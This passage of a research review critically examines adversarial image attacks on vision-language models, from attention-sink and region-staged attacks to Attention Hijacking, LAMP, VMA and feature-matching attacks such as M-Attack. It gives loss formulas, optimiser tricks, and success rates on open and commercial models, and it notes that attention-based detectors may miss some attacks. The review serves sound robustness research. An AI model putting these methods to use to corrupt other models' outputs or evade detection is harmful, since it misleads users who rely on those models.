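The attack raised CHAIR scores without adding many sentences to the captions, and GPT-4 still rated them as fluent. An earlier attack that delays the end marker also raises CHAIR scores, but it makes answers about eight times longer, which a user would notice.

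### The noise baseline

The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the pictures. Their table compares noise at each budget with the attack's best result at any budget, chosen separately for sentences and words. This makes the attack look stronger than it would in a comparison at equal budgets. At 2/255 with beam search, noise raised MiniGPT-4's HSR by 5.22 points, while the attack raised it by 3.29. Noise also had a slightly larger effect than the attack for MiniGPT-4 at 5/255 and for Shikra at 2/255.

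Across the three decoding methods, the attack raised HSR more than noise of the same budget in 33 of 36 comparisons. It raised HSR in all 36, while noise raised it in 15. Averaged over models and decoding methods, the attack's effect grew with the budget, from 3.0 points at 2/255 to 4.2 at 5/255 and 6.2 at 8/255, which is hard to explain by chance. Noise changed HSR by −0.1, 0.0 and −1.4 points at the same budgets.

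The noise results also show roughly how far a figure can move by chance. They have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points and range from −5.0 to +5.2. Some of this variation may be a real effect of noise on particular models, but it has no consistent direction. A rise of two or three points in a single cell is therefore weak evidence of an effect.

The baseline is also weak because Gaussian values cluster around zero. At the same nominal strength, the noise probably changes most pixels less than PGD, which pushes many of them to the limit. Noise that moved every pixel by the full budget in a random direction would have been a harder test. *Poison as Cure* (2025), which optimises perturbations to reduce hallucination, made a similar comparison on eight models. Gaussian noise consistently did worse than an optimised perturbation of equal strength, so the direction of the change matters in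 both cases, not just its size.

### How far to trust the judge

The two human experts who labelled captions of unaltered pictures also labelled captions written under attack at 8/255. Their labels and GPT-4's both showed a rise in HSR. The experts' labels gave a rise of 2.8 points for MiniGPT-4, close to the 3.0 from GPT-4's labels, but only 5.1 points for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 7.9 from GPT-4's.

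Wang and colleagues report only the average of the two experts, so readers cannot tell how often they disagreed. They also don't say whether the experts knew which pictures had been attacked.

The sample size for captions is unknown, but the OK-VQA test may have used 100 questions. Each question earns 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how many of five human annotators gave the same answer as the model. All the reported accuracies are multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be with 100 questions. With that many, one question going from fully right to wrong lowers a model's score by one point, and the standard error of a single score could be close to five points. Differences between two scores on the same questions would be more reliable, but the paper does not give the question-by-question results needed to calculate how much more.

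### Short answers

On OK-VQA, LLaVA-1.5 answered 60.0% of questions correctly with unaltered images, InstructBLIP 56.3%, Shikra 55.3% and MiniGPT-4 40.7%. Adversarial images made using the same model that was tested lowered these scores by up to 7.67 points. The largest drop overall, 9 points, occurred when InstructBLIP was given images made using MiniGPT-4.

Accuracy rose in 8 of the 48 combinations of model, surrogate and budget. Four of these rises were in MiniGPT-4, and the largest of the four was 3 points, for images made on LLaVA-1.5. Shikra gained 1.33 points at a budget of 2/255 from images made on Shikra itself. The researchers suggest that limitations in the human answers may explain the rises, but with about 100 questions, chance would also explain them. Across all 48 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points, and the average fall grew from 1.2 points at the smallest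 budget to 3.9 at the largest.

A wrong answer on OK-VQA is not necessarily a hallucination. The model may have identified what the picture shows but lacked the fact needed to answer, or it may have given a correct answer in different words from the annotators'. There is no noise baseline for this task either.

### Transfer and the shared encoder

The strongest transfer result came from images made on LLaVA-1.5 and shown to Shikra, which raised Shikra's HSR by 10.90 points and its share of hallucinated words by 12.74 points with beam search. The same images raised LLaVA-1.5's HSR by only 2.74 points. Shikra's HSR also rose by 10.7 points with greedy search and 9.6 with nucleus sampling. At the other extreme, images made on InstructBLIP lowered LLaVA-1.5's HSR by 0.20 points with beam search.

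Wang and colleagues noticed that the attack transfers better between models with the same type of vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra both use CLIP, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA. Averaged over the three decoding methods, HSR rose by 6.8 points when the surrogate and target had the same type of encoder and by 3.0 points when the types differed. The same images raised HSR by 6.3 points on the surrogates themselves.

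An image did about as much harm to a different language model behind the same type of encoder as to the model it was made for. The attack's losses act on attention and internal states near the end of the surrogate's language model, so if the harm depended on that model's details, it should shrink when another model replaces it. The figures suggest instead that much of the damage happens in the encoder. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of models, and Shikra, which was easy to attack with images made for almost any model, raises the average.

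The share of hallucinated words rose by 3.40 points on GPT-4o mini and 5.32 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and accuracy on OK-VQA fell for both commercial models. The researchers did not try random noise on these models. On InstructBLIP, random noise at 5/255 raised the share of hallucinated words by 5.29 points with beam search, so rises of this size could come from ordinary variation.

### What the models invented

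Human experts sorted the hallucinations into five types. The open models more often fabricated content, while the commercial models more often got an attribute or a relation wrong. The published examples fit this pattern. InstructBLIP placed a dog catching a frisbee at a swimming pool when the picture was unaltered, and in a stadium with a large audience when it was attacked. LLaVA-1.5 added a person at the foot of a clock tower, and MiniGPT-4 added a few more people around a girl on a surfboard. Shikra described a bowl as holding only banana slices before the attack, and reported a piece of bread and some carrots in it afterward.

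The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes attacks of this kind as inducing extra sinks "to amplify dataset bias", but Wang and colleagues did not measure that effect. They discuss biased training data as a cause of hallucination, but they never compared the objects that appeared under attack with the training data. Three of the four examples add people, who are common in photographs, but four examples chosen by the researchers can't show whether the attack amplifies dataset bias.

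### Methods for reducing hallucination, under attack

Wang and colleagues also attacked models that use one of five methods for reducing hallucination. None of the five was designed with adversarial images in mind.

- OPERA penalises the stripes of attention sinks during beam search.
- VCD, short for visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on the picture and on a distorted copy, then uses the difference to adjust the word scores.
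- Less is More fine-tunes the model to end its answer in time, before it starts to add details it cannot see.
- LRV-Instruction fine-tunes the model on a dataset that includes negative examples, so that it learns to recognise a request that does not fit the picture.
- LURE trains a second model to find likely hallucinations in a finished answer and rewrite them.

The table gives HSR in percent. The rows without a defence are for beam search.

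| Model and method | Unaltered | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no defence | 59.62 | 60.26 | 62.36 | 65.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 50.27 | 53.50 | 52.33 | 55.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 51.38 | 54.46 | 57.69 | 62.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Less is More | 43.74 | 46.22 | 47.68 | 52.77 |
| MiniGPT-4, no defence | 58.13 | 61.42 | 61.02 | 64.59 |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 43.71 | 57.09 | 60.78 | 59.03 |
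| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 67.19 | 69.73 | 70.75 | 71.43 |
| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 48.57 | 58.21 | 59.42 | 59.97 |

The researchers conclude that the attack broke all of these methods and returned hallucination to the level of an undefended model, but with OPERA this is true only for MiniGPT-4, not LLaVA-1.5. The attack raised MiniGPT-4's HSR with OPERA from 43.71% to 60.78%, above the undefended model's 58.13% on unaltered pictures. LLaVA-1.5's HSR with OPERA peaked at 55.86%, below the undefended model's 59.62%. OPERA lowered LLaVA-1.5's HSR by 9.4 points on unaltered pictures and by 7 to 10 points on attacked ones, so it kept most or all of its benefit. On MiniGPT-4, the benefit shrank from 14.4 points to between 0.2 and 5.6.

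OPERA failed against this attack, even though it was designed to suppress sinks and should have been the best-suited method. Wang and colleagues suggest that it failed because it targets only naturally occurring sinks. That might explain the result on MiniGPT-4. But on LLaVA-1.5 at 8/255, the attack added 5.6 points with OPERA and 5.5 without it, which is what we would expect if the extra errors had little to do with sinks.

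OPERA only works with beam search, so its baseline is clear. Whether the other methods still protected the model under attack depends on the decoding method, which the paper does not specify for them. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5 had an HSR of 59.6% with beam search, 45.2% with greedy search and 48.0% with nucleus sampling. Less is More had 52.8% under attack at 8/255, which is better than the beam search figure but worse than the other two. VCD reached 62.4% under attack, which is worse than all three, but its 51.4% on unaltered pictures was already worse than greedy search or nucleus sampling without a defence. LURE lost its protection whichever baseline is used.

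The researchers illustrate their claim with LRV-Instruction, which is a strange choice because MiniGPT-4 had an HSR of 67.2% with it and 54% to 58% without it. On this measure, LRV-Instruction gave no protection for the attack to remove. The gains from such methods can be small in other tests too. In one POPE setting with unaltered pictures in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026), LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 81.5% with greedy search, 81.6% with OPERA and 80.6% with VCD.

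The researchers' own defence, which stops the answer before the first sink, makes captions much shorter and lowers their quality. InstructBLIP's captions shrank from 103 words to 47 and MiniGPT-4's from 80 to 51. Their GPT-4 quality scores fell by about a third, from 8.58 to 5.55 and from 8.81 to 6.39. (The paper's text gives a fall of 63.67%, which does not match these scores.) Under the strongest attack, InstructBLIP wrote about 32 hallucinated words per picture with the defence and 77 without it, but the drop is mostly because it said less about the picture.

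### Correction methods and other image attacks

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra*, compared three methods that check an answer after the model has written it. Woodpecker picks out the objects in an answer and uses other vision models to look for them in the picture. LogicCheckGPT prompts the model with related questions and checks its answers for contradictions. Hydra, the researchers' own method, uses a language model to query several vision models and sends follow-up queries when their answers conflict. The two attacks in the study, Adversarial Illusions and AttackVLM, distort the picture's features and do not target attention sinks.

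With LLaVA-1.5 and POPE's popular list, Adversarial Illusions lowered Hydra's accuracy from 93.7% to 87.3% and Woodpecker's from 85.0% to 73.3%, while LogicCheckGPT's fell only one point from 85.3%. With mPLUG-Owl and random absent objects, Hydra led LogicCheckGPT by five points before the attacks, but the two tied at 86.0% under one attack and 88.7% under the other. Hydra's lead over LogicCheckGPT on unaltered pictures therefore shrank or disappeared under attack.

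With Woodpecker correcting mPLUG-Owl, Adversarial Illusions lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 77.7% and the share of "yes" answers from 46.7% to 37.0%. These figures imply that the system missed 16% of present objects without the attack and 35% with it. It wrongly said "yes" to about 9% of absent objects in both cases, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from missed objects.

Captions showed no clear increase in hallucination either. Without any correction, the share of captions with an invented object fell in five of six combinations of model and attack, for example from 84% to 74% for MiniGPT-4 under Adversarial Illusions. In the sixth it rose by two points, or one caption out of 50. In most cases, though, invented objects made up a slightly larger share of all objects mentioned. The researchers leave the improvements under attack as an open question. Hydra had the lower share of captions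 with invented objects in every undefended setting, but it also left out more real objects. It reduced MiniGPT-4's coverage of the objects in unaltered pictures from 66.2% to 52.7%.

A follow-up paper, *ORCA* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025), reports an average gain of 20 points on attacked POPE pictures. It does not independently confirm the Hydra results, because the two papers share three authors and report identical scores on unaltered POPE pictures. Part of the gain also reflects a weak starting point. On its own, mPLUG-Owl answers "yes" to nearly every question and scores little better than chance, with or without an attack.

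*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (2025) tests a decoding method on a larger set of 1,000 pictures with untargeted perturbations. On Phi-3.5 Vision, the method improved performance by nearly 3%, whether the attack ran for 100 steps or 500.

### Newer models

The six models that Wang and colleagues attacked are two to three years old, and no independent group appears to have published a replication on them or their successors. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues release their code only on request and for research purposes.

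Studies of newer models use other attacks. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) covers InternVL-2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and compares its method with PGD and two other attacks. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) made captions match a text chosen by the attacker for 42% of pictures with GPT-5 mini, 35% with Gemini 3 Pro and 67% with LLaVA-1.5. They used a budget of 16/255, twice the largest in the sink experiments, and did not include the sink attack in their main comparison. These results show that altered pictures can still manipulate newer models, but they measure matches with a chosen text rather than hallucination. How much the sink attack would raise newer models' hallucination rates is unknown.

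## Attacks that shift attention between parts of the input

The sink attack draws attention to a word in the model's own answer. Other attacks change how a model divides its attention among parts of the input, such as two regions of a picture, a picture and a question, or several pictures in one prompt. Four such attacks, published between 2024 and 2026, shift attention in different directions, and all make models give wrong answers. Only two of the studies test for hallucination, and both tests are hard to interpret.

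### From one region of a picture to the next

In February 2026, Kwak and colleagues published an attack that alters a picture until models describe it with a false caption chosen by the attacker, such as one about two giraffes beside a beige building. The attack uses attention to decide which patches to alter and in what order, because the perturbation budget is 16/255 and altering an unimportant patch of sky uses up the allowance there with little effect.

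The researchers first checked that attention marks sensitive places. They took 50 pairs of picture and target caption, sampled 20 regions for each pair, applied a single gradient step to each region and recorded how much the attack's loss changed. In most layers of three open models, regions with more attention tended to produce larger changes. The link was strongest in layer 29 of Qwen3-VL-8B, so the attack takes its attention map from there:

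1. Map: have Qwen3-VL-8B describe the original picture, and average the attention that the words of its answer give to each patch. The map stays fixed from then on.
2. Schedule: go through ten stages that cover the top 10% of patches, then the top 20%, and so on. Pick three hotspots in each stage, with limited overlap.
3. Update: spend ten steps on each of the 30 hotspots. Each step takes a random crop inside the hotspot and makes its CLIP vector more similar to that of the false caption, averaged over three CLIP models.
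4. Clip: keep every value within the budget, as in PGD.

All of this runs on open models, so the attacker needs no access to the target.

The order of the stages comes from a rule about where attention goes when it leaves a hotspot. Let zⱼ be the score of visual token j. Its share of the attention within the picture is

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(z) over all visual tokens. Suppose the attack changes only the scores inside the hotspot. For a token outside it, exp(zⱼ) stays the same while Z changes to Z′, so the new share is

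a′ⱼ = aⱼ · Z / Z′

Every token outside the hotspot is therefore multiplied by the same factor. If the hotspot's total share falls from m to m′, the rest of the picture must rise from 1 − m to 1 − m′, because the shares sum to one. The factor is then

Z / Z′ = (1 − m′) / (1 − m)

If three regions have attention shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the share of the first, the hotspot, falls to 0.2, the other two shares are multiplied by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and rise to 0.48 and 0.32. They gain 0.18 and 0.12, in the same 3 to 2 ratio as their earlier shares. The region that started at 0.3 now has the most attention, and the attack moves there next.

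The rule assumes that changing the pixels of one region does not change the scores of other regions. This can only be roughly true, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. The rule also covers only shares of attention within the picture. In the model, text tokens compete for the same attention. Under the same assumption, their shares would grow by the same factor as those of the other regions, so the picture would lose attention to the text. Kwak and colleagues did not report whether this happens.

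They tested the rule on Qwen3-VL-8B with 1,000 pairs of pictures and target captions, attacking the 10% of patches with the most attention. These patches lost about half of their attention. The next 10% gained 43% on average, and the remaining 80% gained 27%. The rule correctly predicted that the other patches would gain attention, but it also predicted that both groups would gain the same percentage, about 32% given these averages.

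The correlation between predicted and actual gains was r = 0.409 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰). It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation. The researchers say they averaged the gains over everything outside the hotspot, but they must have computed the correlation some other way. Since shares sum to one, the rest of the picture gains whatever the hotspot loses, so the predicted and actual averages would be identical for every picture and r would be exactly 1. The separate correlations are more informative, at 0.363 for the next 10% of patches and 0.702 for the remaining 80%. The second is bound to be fairly high because those patches make up most of the area that can absorb the released attention.

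When the researchers attacked random regions instead, the hotspot also lost attention, but most of the lost attention went to regions that had received little before. In these attacks, the rule's predictions did not correlate with what happened.

The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, on five commercial models from 2025, alongside that of the better of two earlier attacks that choose regions at random.

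| Model | Best earlier attack | Staged attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 68 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 45 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 52 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25 | 35 |

An attack counts as successful if a language model rates the caption's similarity to the target above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a caption with the right subject can pass even if it lacks several details. With a threshold of 0.8, the average success rate over four models drops from 49% to 19%, though the best earlier attack reaches only 11%.

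On Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the attention-guided attack's gain over earlier attacks came from something other than the attention map. The same schedule succeeded 51.8% of the time with high-attention regions, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with low-attention regions. Even the low-attention version did about ten points better than the best earlier attack. The order of the regions may explain part of the gain. Staying on one hotspot throughout lowered the average success rate over four models from 49% to 35%, but that version also confined its changes to a small part of the picture, which would weaken any attack.

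These rates measure how often the model's caption matched the chosen one, not how often the model hallucinated. When the attack failed, the model's caption may have been accurate or wrong in some other way.

### Attention can change without being the target

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, attack only the vision encoder. Their perturbation, VEV-UAP, is universal, meaning that one fixed pattern works on any picture. They optimised it on 200,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, without questions or a language model.

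To find the encoder's weak point, the researchers made separate image perturbations to distort its attention weights, queries, keys and values in early, middle and late layers, then asked models to name the main object in each picture. On LLaVA-1.5, distorting the values in the middle layers changed the answer for 93.6% of pictures, compared with 88.3% for the attention weights, 48.0% for the keys and 35.8% for the queries in those layers. Distorting the values in every layer changed only 21.8% of answers. Values had a much smaller advantage over queries and keys on InstructBLIP, where the middle-layer figures were 93.7% for values, 92.3% for queries and 91.5% for keys.

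The finished attack made the value vectors in some layers look nearly the same for every image, so much of the information that distinguishes one image from another was lost before it could reach the language model.

Attention inside the language model also changed. Kim and colleagues show attention maps for five models, and the usual structure is blurred. Both visual and text tokens are affected: tokens that had received a lot of attention lose it, and others that had received little gain it. The researchers give no totals, so it is unclear whether the image as a whole gained or lost attention.

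This side effect occurs because the language model computes the keys of the visual tokens from the encoder's output. Distorting that output changes the tokens' attention scores, which in turn changes every token's weight. An abnormal attention map in an attacked model is therefore weak evidence that attention caused the error, because the same damaged visual tokens could have produced both the map and the error.

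The study used POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. On its random list, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 51.6% for LLaVA-1.5, from 84.4% to 55.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 88.1% to 69.5% for InstructBLIP. Without the share of "yes" answers, these figures do not show whether the models invented objects or missed real ones.

LLaVA-1.5 may have done neither. Its score on the multiple-choice ScienceQA test fell from 73.4% to 0.7%, far below what guessing would give, so it had almost stopped giving valid answers. The published examples show it repeating meaningless phrases. If it did the same on POPE, a scoring program that counted all such answers as "yes", or all as "no", would report 50% accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL still scored 66.3% on ScienceQA under attack, compared with 76.0% before. It could evidently still answer questions, so its drop on POPE is better evidence of what it could see.

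Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the hallucination in captions from 1 to 10. The average for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 2.25 to 9.30. But they told GPT-4o to treat refusals and irrelevant text as severe errors too, so the score doesn't distinguish captions that invent objects from captions that are nonsense.

### Making the picture dominate the question

An adversarial image optimised for one question often fails when the user asks a different one. *Attention Hijacking*, from May 2026, addresses this by shifting the model's attention from the question towards the image. The attacker has full access to the model and wants it to give one fixed response, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", whatever the user asks.

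The idea came from observing PGD attacks on InternVL-2.5. As an attack progressed, the response tokens attended more to the image and less to the text in a few middle-layer attention heads. With new questions, this pattern held when the attack still worked but not when it failed.

The new attack adds a term to the usual loss on the target response. For each selected head and each token of the response, it takes the average attention per visual token, A_img, and the average per text token, A_txt, and adds the penalty

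max(0, r − A_img / A_txt)²

The researchers set r to 1.5 and applied the penalty to 40% of the heads in every layer. If the average visual token gets half as much attention as the average text token, the ratio is 0.5 and the penalty is 1. The penalty falls to zero when the ratio reaches 1.5. Because the ratio compares averages per token, a ratio of 1.5 with 500 visual tokens and 20 text tokens gives the picture 37.5 times as much total attention as the text.

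The table shows how often the models gave exactly the target response, in percent, averaged over five targets. The budget was 16/255.

| Model | Reworded question, PGD | Reworded question, new attack | Unrelated question, PGD | Unrelated question, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | 34.1 | 97.1 | 3.5 | 95.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0 | 86.0 | 23.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.2 | 79.0 | 1.6 | 66.2 |
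| DeepSeek-VL | 83.1 | 89.0 | 29.6 | 64.5 |

Some of this gain comes from other changes, such as a shrinking step size and using several wordings during optimisation. The researchers therefore removed the attention term and kept everything else. On InternVL-2.5, success for the refusal quoted above fell from 99.6% to 14.0% with unrelated questions. With reworded questions it fell only to 90.7%. This is much stronger evidence for a role of attention than a changed attention map, because only the attention term differed.

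The attack's success also depends on the formula used to raise attention to the picture. The researchers tested three other formulas. Success on unrelated questions was 93.3% with a formula that raises the ratio without limit, 73.0% with one that sets a fixed gap between the two averages, and 20.0% with one that pushes all attention onto the picture and spreads it evenly. The last formula may conflict with the goal of producing the target response.

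*Attention Hijacking* also offers a theoretical explanation. The question's direct contribution to the next word is the attention-weighted sum of the text tokens' values. If those values have a limited size, the most that changing the question can alter this contribution is proportional to the total attention on the text, so cutting that attention to a quarter cuts the limit to a quarter. The argument treats the network as roughly linear and leaves out indirect routes, such as information about the question carried by words the model has already written.

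The researchers tested hallucination on 100 pictures from POPE, with six questions each. They optimised each picture on one question to produce the response "No, there is nothing in the image", then tested it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini judged 22% of answers to be hallucinated for unaltered pictures, 39.6% under PGD and 95.6% under the new attack.

These figures are not comparable with ordinary POPE scores, because "no" is the correct answer to half of the benchmark's questions. The judge must also have counted the claim that the picture is empty as a hallucination to reach 95.6%. That claim is false, but it denies what is there rather than inventing something. The attacker also chose the sentence in advance, so the result doesn't show that attention to the picture makes a model hallucinate spontaneously. With other targets, the same attention term helped produce refusals, harmful answers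 and text thousands of tokens long.

Adversarial images made on InternVL-2.5 had little effect on the other models, and the baseline attacks also transferred poorly. The researchers suggest that models arrange their attention differently, so a pattern the attack creates in one may not appear in another.

### Altered pictures among clean ones

In *LAMP*, Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) consider prompts with several pictures, only some of which the attacker controls. For example, a model that reads a web page might receive two altered advertisements among a dozen ordinary photographs. The attacker doesn't know how many pictures there will be or what order they will be in.

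The researchers learned universal patterns with a budget of 12/255 on Mantis-CLIP, an open model for prompts with several pictures, and then applied them to other models. The loss has five terms. One lowers the probability of the correct answer, and two push the model's internal states and attention maps away from those for clean pictures. The other two are specific to prompts with several pictures:

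- The "contagious" term adds up the attention that tokens of clean pictures and of the text give to tokens of altered pictures, and rewards a higher total. Clean tokens then take in content from the altered ones.
- The index term lowers the attention that picture tokens give to labels such as "image 1", so that the attack depends less on where the altered picture appears.

Attention runs only backwards, so an altered picture can affect only the clean pictures that come after it. Altering the first two pictures worked best, but altering the last two was only slightly worse, even though no clean pictures came after them. The attack does not depend on spreading from picture to picture, because the question usually comes after all the pictures and its tokens can attend to the altered ones directly.

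Averaged over seven models and five benchmarks, 75.8% of answers were wrong under the attack, compared with 56.3% under the best earlier attacks. The earlier attacks included the first version of Kim and colleagues' universal pattern. Many of these errors may be no worse than guesses, since a model that guesses among four options is wrong 75% of the time. On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, the attack's success rate averaged 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the attack altered two pictures there, as it did in the main tests, there was also no clean picture left for it to affect.

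The evidence for contagion is mixed. An appendix to *LAMP* (2026) shows one prompt in which clean tokens attend more to the altered pictures after training with the contagious term alone. It also defines a contamination index, which multiplies the attention from a clean token to an altered one by the distance between their internal states, then averages over all pairs. With the contagious term, the index rose from 0.14 to 0.31 and the success rate on one benchmark rose from 61.1% to 73.4%. But in another table, the success rate without the term is 70.3% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the gain is either 12 points or 3. The index could also rise without any change in attention if the internal states moved apart.

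Ishmam and colleagues measured task failure, not hallucination. A wrong multiple-choice answer does not show how the model interpreted the pictures. They also tested captions and report that CLIPScore fell by 0.33, but this score measures how relevant a caption is to the image, not whether the caption is true.

### Towards the picture or away from it

The table sets the four attacks beside the sink attack.

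| Attack | Direction of the shift in attention | Evidence for the shift | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink attack | To a word in the answer, away from everything else | Built into the loss; example maps | Hallucinated sentences and words |
| Kwak and colleagues | From one region of the picture to others | Measured on 1,000 pairs | Match with a chosen caption |
| Kim and colleagues | Blurred, with no clear direction | Example maps | Task scores, POPE accuracy, a mixed hallucination rating |
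| *Attention Hijacking* | From the question to the picture | Built into the loss; example maps; a test without the term | Exact match with a chosen response; a judge's hallucination rate |
| Ishmam and colleagues | From clean pictures and text to altered pictures | Built into the loss; one averaged map; an index | Wrong answers |

The sink attack reduces the model's attention to the picture, while *Attention Hijacking* raises it above its usual share, and both lead to false statements. A model can make errors by relying too little on an accurate picture or by relying heavily on visual tokens that an attacker has corrupted, so total attention to the picture does not by itself predict hallucination.

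Kwak and colleagues' work adds another reason. They measured attention as shares of the picture's total, which always sum to one, so the shifts they found were all between parts of the picture. A detector that measured only the total would miss them.

These attacks seem to work better when the model attends to the part of the input that the attacker altered, whether that is the picture or the text. *Attention Hijacking* includes a reversed version in which the attacker optimises a piece of the prompt, leaves the picture unchanged and raises attention to the text. The resulting prompt produced the target response for 98.0% of unrelated pictures, compared with 91.0% for PGD. The contagious term in *LAMP* likewise draws attention to the altered pictures. The staged region attack is an exception, because attention moves away from the regions it alters.

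This limits the use of attention as a warning sign. A detector like the one tested on LLaVA-1.5, which flags objects when the middle layers give the image little attention, might well miss an attack designed to raise that attention. None of these studies tested this.

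## Attacks that aim at output words or image features

An attacker can also optimise an image to change the words of the answer or the vectors that the vision encoder produces, without targeting attention. Attacks on the words can make a model output an exact sentence, but they rarely work on any model except the one they were made on. Attacks on the encoder's vectors can work on commercial models but give less control over the wording. Most studies of these attacks count a success when the answer contains what the attacker chose or no longer fits the picture, but neither result is evidence that the model invents more on its own.

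### Steering each word

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, present the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA). Despite the paper's title, the attack has no term for attention. It takes a picture x, a prompt p and a target text y, and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

P(y | x + δ, p) = P(y₁ | x + δ, p) · P(y₂ | y₁, x + δ, p) · …

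This is the usual targeted loss in another form, because maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. Long targets are harder because each extra token lowers the product. If every token has a probability of 0.9, five tokens together have a probability of 0.59 and twenty have 0.12.

The new part is the optimiser. Ordinary PGD failed to produce the exact target text on LLaVA, so the researchers made two changes. The first replaces the sign step with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and of its square. (The paper calls these first-order and second-order momentum, but the attack computes no second derivatives.) Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a pixel changes by a full step if its gradient keeps the same sign and hardly changes if the sign flips back and forth.

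The second change removes the clipping. Each pixel value becomes

lower limit + σ(z) · (upper limit − lower limit)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a pixel at 100 with a budget of 8 levels, z = 0 gives 100 and z = 2 gives 106.1, and no value of z can take it past 108. On the model Phi-3, the attack succeeded 71% of the time without either change and needed 104 rounds on average. With both, it succeeded 96% of the time in 26 rounds. Across four open models, VMA produced the chosen sentence in about 90% of trials.

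For the hallucination test, the researchers took pictures from POPE and asked about one object that was present in each. They counted a wrong "no" as a hallucination. On unaltered pictures, the four models wrongly said "no" 0.3% to 6.7% of the time. With a budget of only 4/255, the rate was 99% to 100%. (The paper gives the sample as 518 pictures, but its percentages fit 583.)

These figures show near-total control over a one-word answer, but they are not evidence that the attack makes a model invent objects, because the test had no questions about absent objects. The claim of an empty picture in *Attention Hijacking* is not evidence of invention either.

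A few published examples come closer to spontaneous error. The researchers optimised a picture so that LLaVA gave a false answer to one question, then asked a related one. A picture that made LLaVA name Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web also made it call him the father of the Web. The false answer seems to carry over to a new wording, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens or what LLaVA answered with the unaltered picture.

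VMA needs the weights of the model it attacks, and Wang, Wang and colleagues report that its images transfer poorly to other architectures.

### Matching the features of another picture

Feature attacks avoid the language model altogether. The attacker picks a target picture and alters the original until a surrogate encoder f gives both nearly the same vector, by maximising

cos(f(x + δ), f(x_target))

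If the commercial model's encoder represents pictures much as the surrogate's does, it will also match the altered picture to the target. AttackVLM established this approach in 2023, using CLIP and a similar network, BLIP, as surrogates. It found that matching a target picture worked better than matching a target caption. An attacker who has only a caption can first generate a picture from it.

AttackVLM works well when the surrogate is close to the target. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it using the target model's own encoder and a budget of 8/255. BLIP-2 described the target picture 69% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT did so 34% of the time. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested AttackVLM on commercial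 models with a larger budget of 16/255, and it succeeded on only 2% of pictures with GPT-4o and at most 1% with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

Li, Zhao and colleagues examined why such attacks failed. They found that the perturbations were close to uniform noise, without recognisable detail. Many of the failed pictures led to vague answers with words like "blurry" or "abstract". For AttackVLM, the share of such answers among failed pictures was 6% with GPT-4o and 45% with Gemini 2.0.

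At every step, M-Attack takes a random crop covering 50% to 100% of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size and matches it to the target, averaging over three surrogate CLIP models. Because any region may be matched to the target on its own, recognisable pieces of the target build up in the perturbation. Matching whole pictures instead gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models, which suggests that it overfits to the surrogates.

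On a set of 100 pictures, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. An attack counted as a success if a judge rated the similarity between the model's caption and the target picture's caption above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack conveyed the target's subject much more reliably than its details. When the researchers labelled each target with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", GPT-4o's captions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of pictures, at least half for 54%, and all of them for only 13%.

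FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), tries to carry over more of those details. It matches the vectors of individual patches as well as the vector for the whole picture. It groups each picture's patches into clusters and pairs the clusters by optimal transport, which finds the way to move a fixed amount of "mass" from one set to another with the smallest average distance. Suppose each picture has two clusters that hold half the mass each. The first picture's first cluster is at distances 0.1 and 0.8 from the second picture's two clusters, and its second cluster is at distances 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing first with first and second with second gives an average distance of 0.15, while spreading the mass evenly gives 0.45. The attack then reduces the average distance of the best pairing. On the most resistant closed model, it succeeded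 28.4% of the time, compared with 17.9% for M-Attack.

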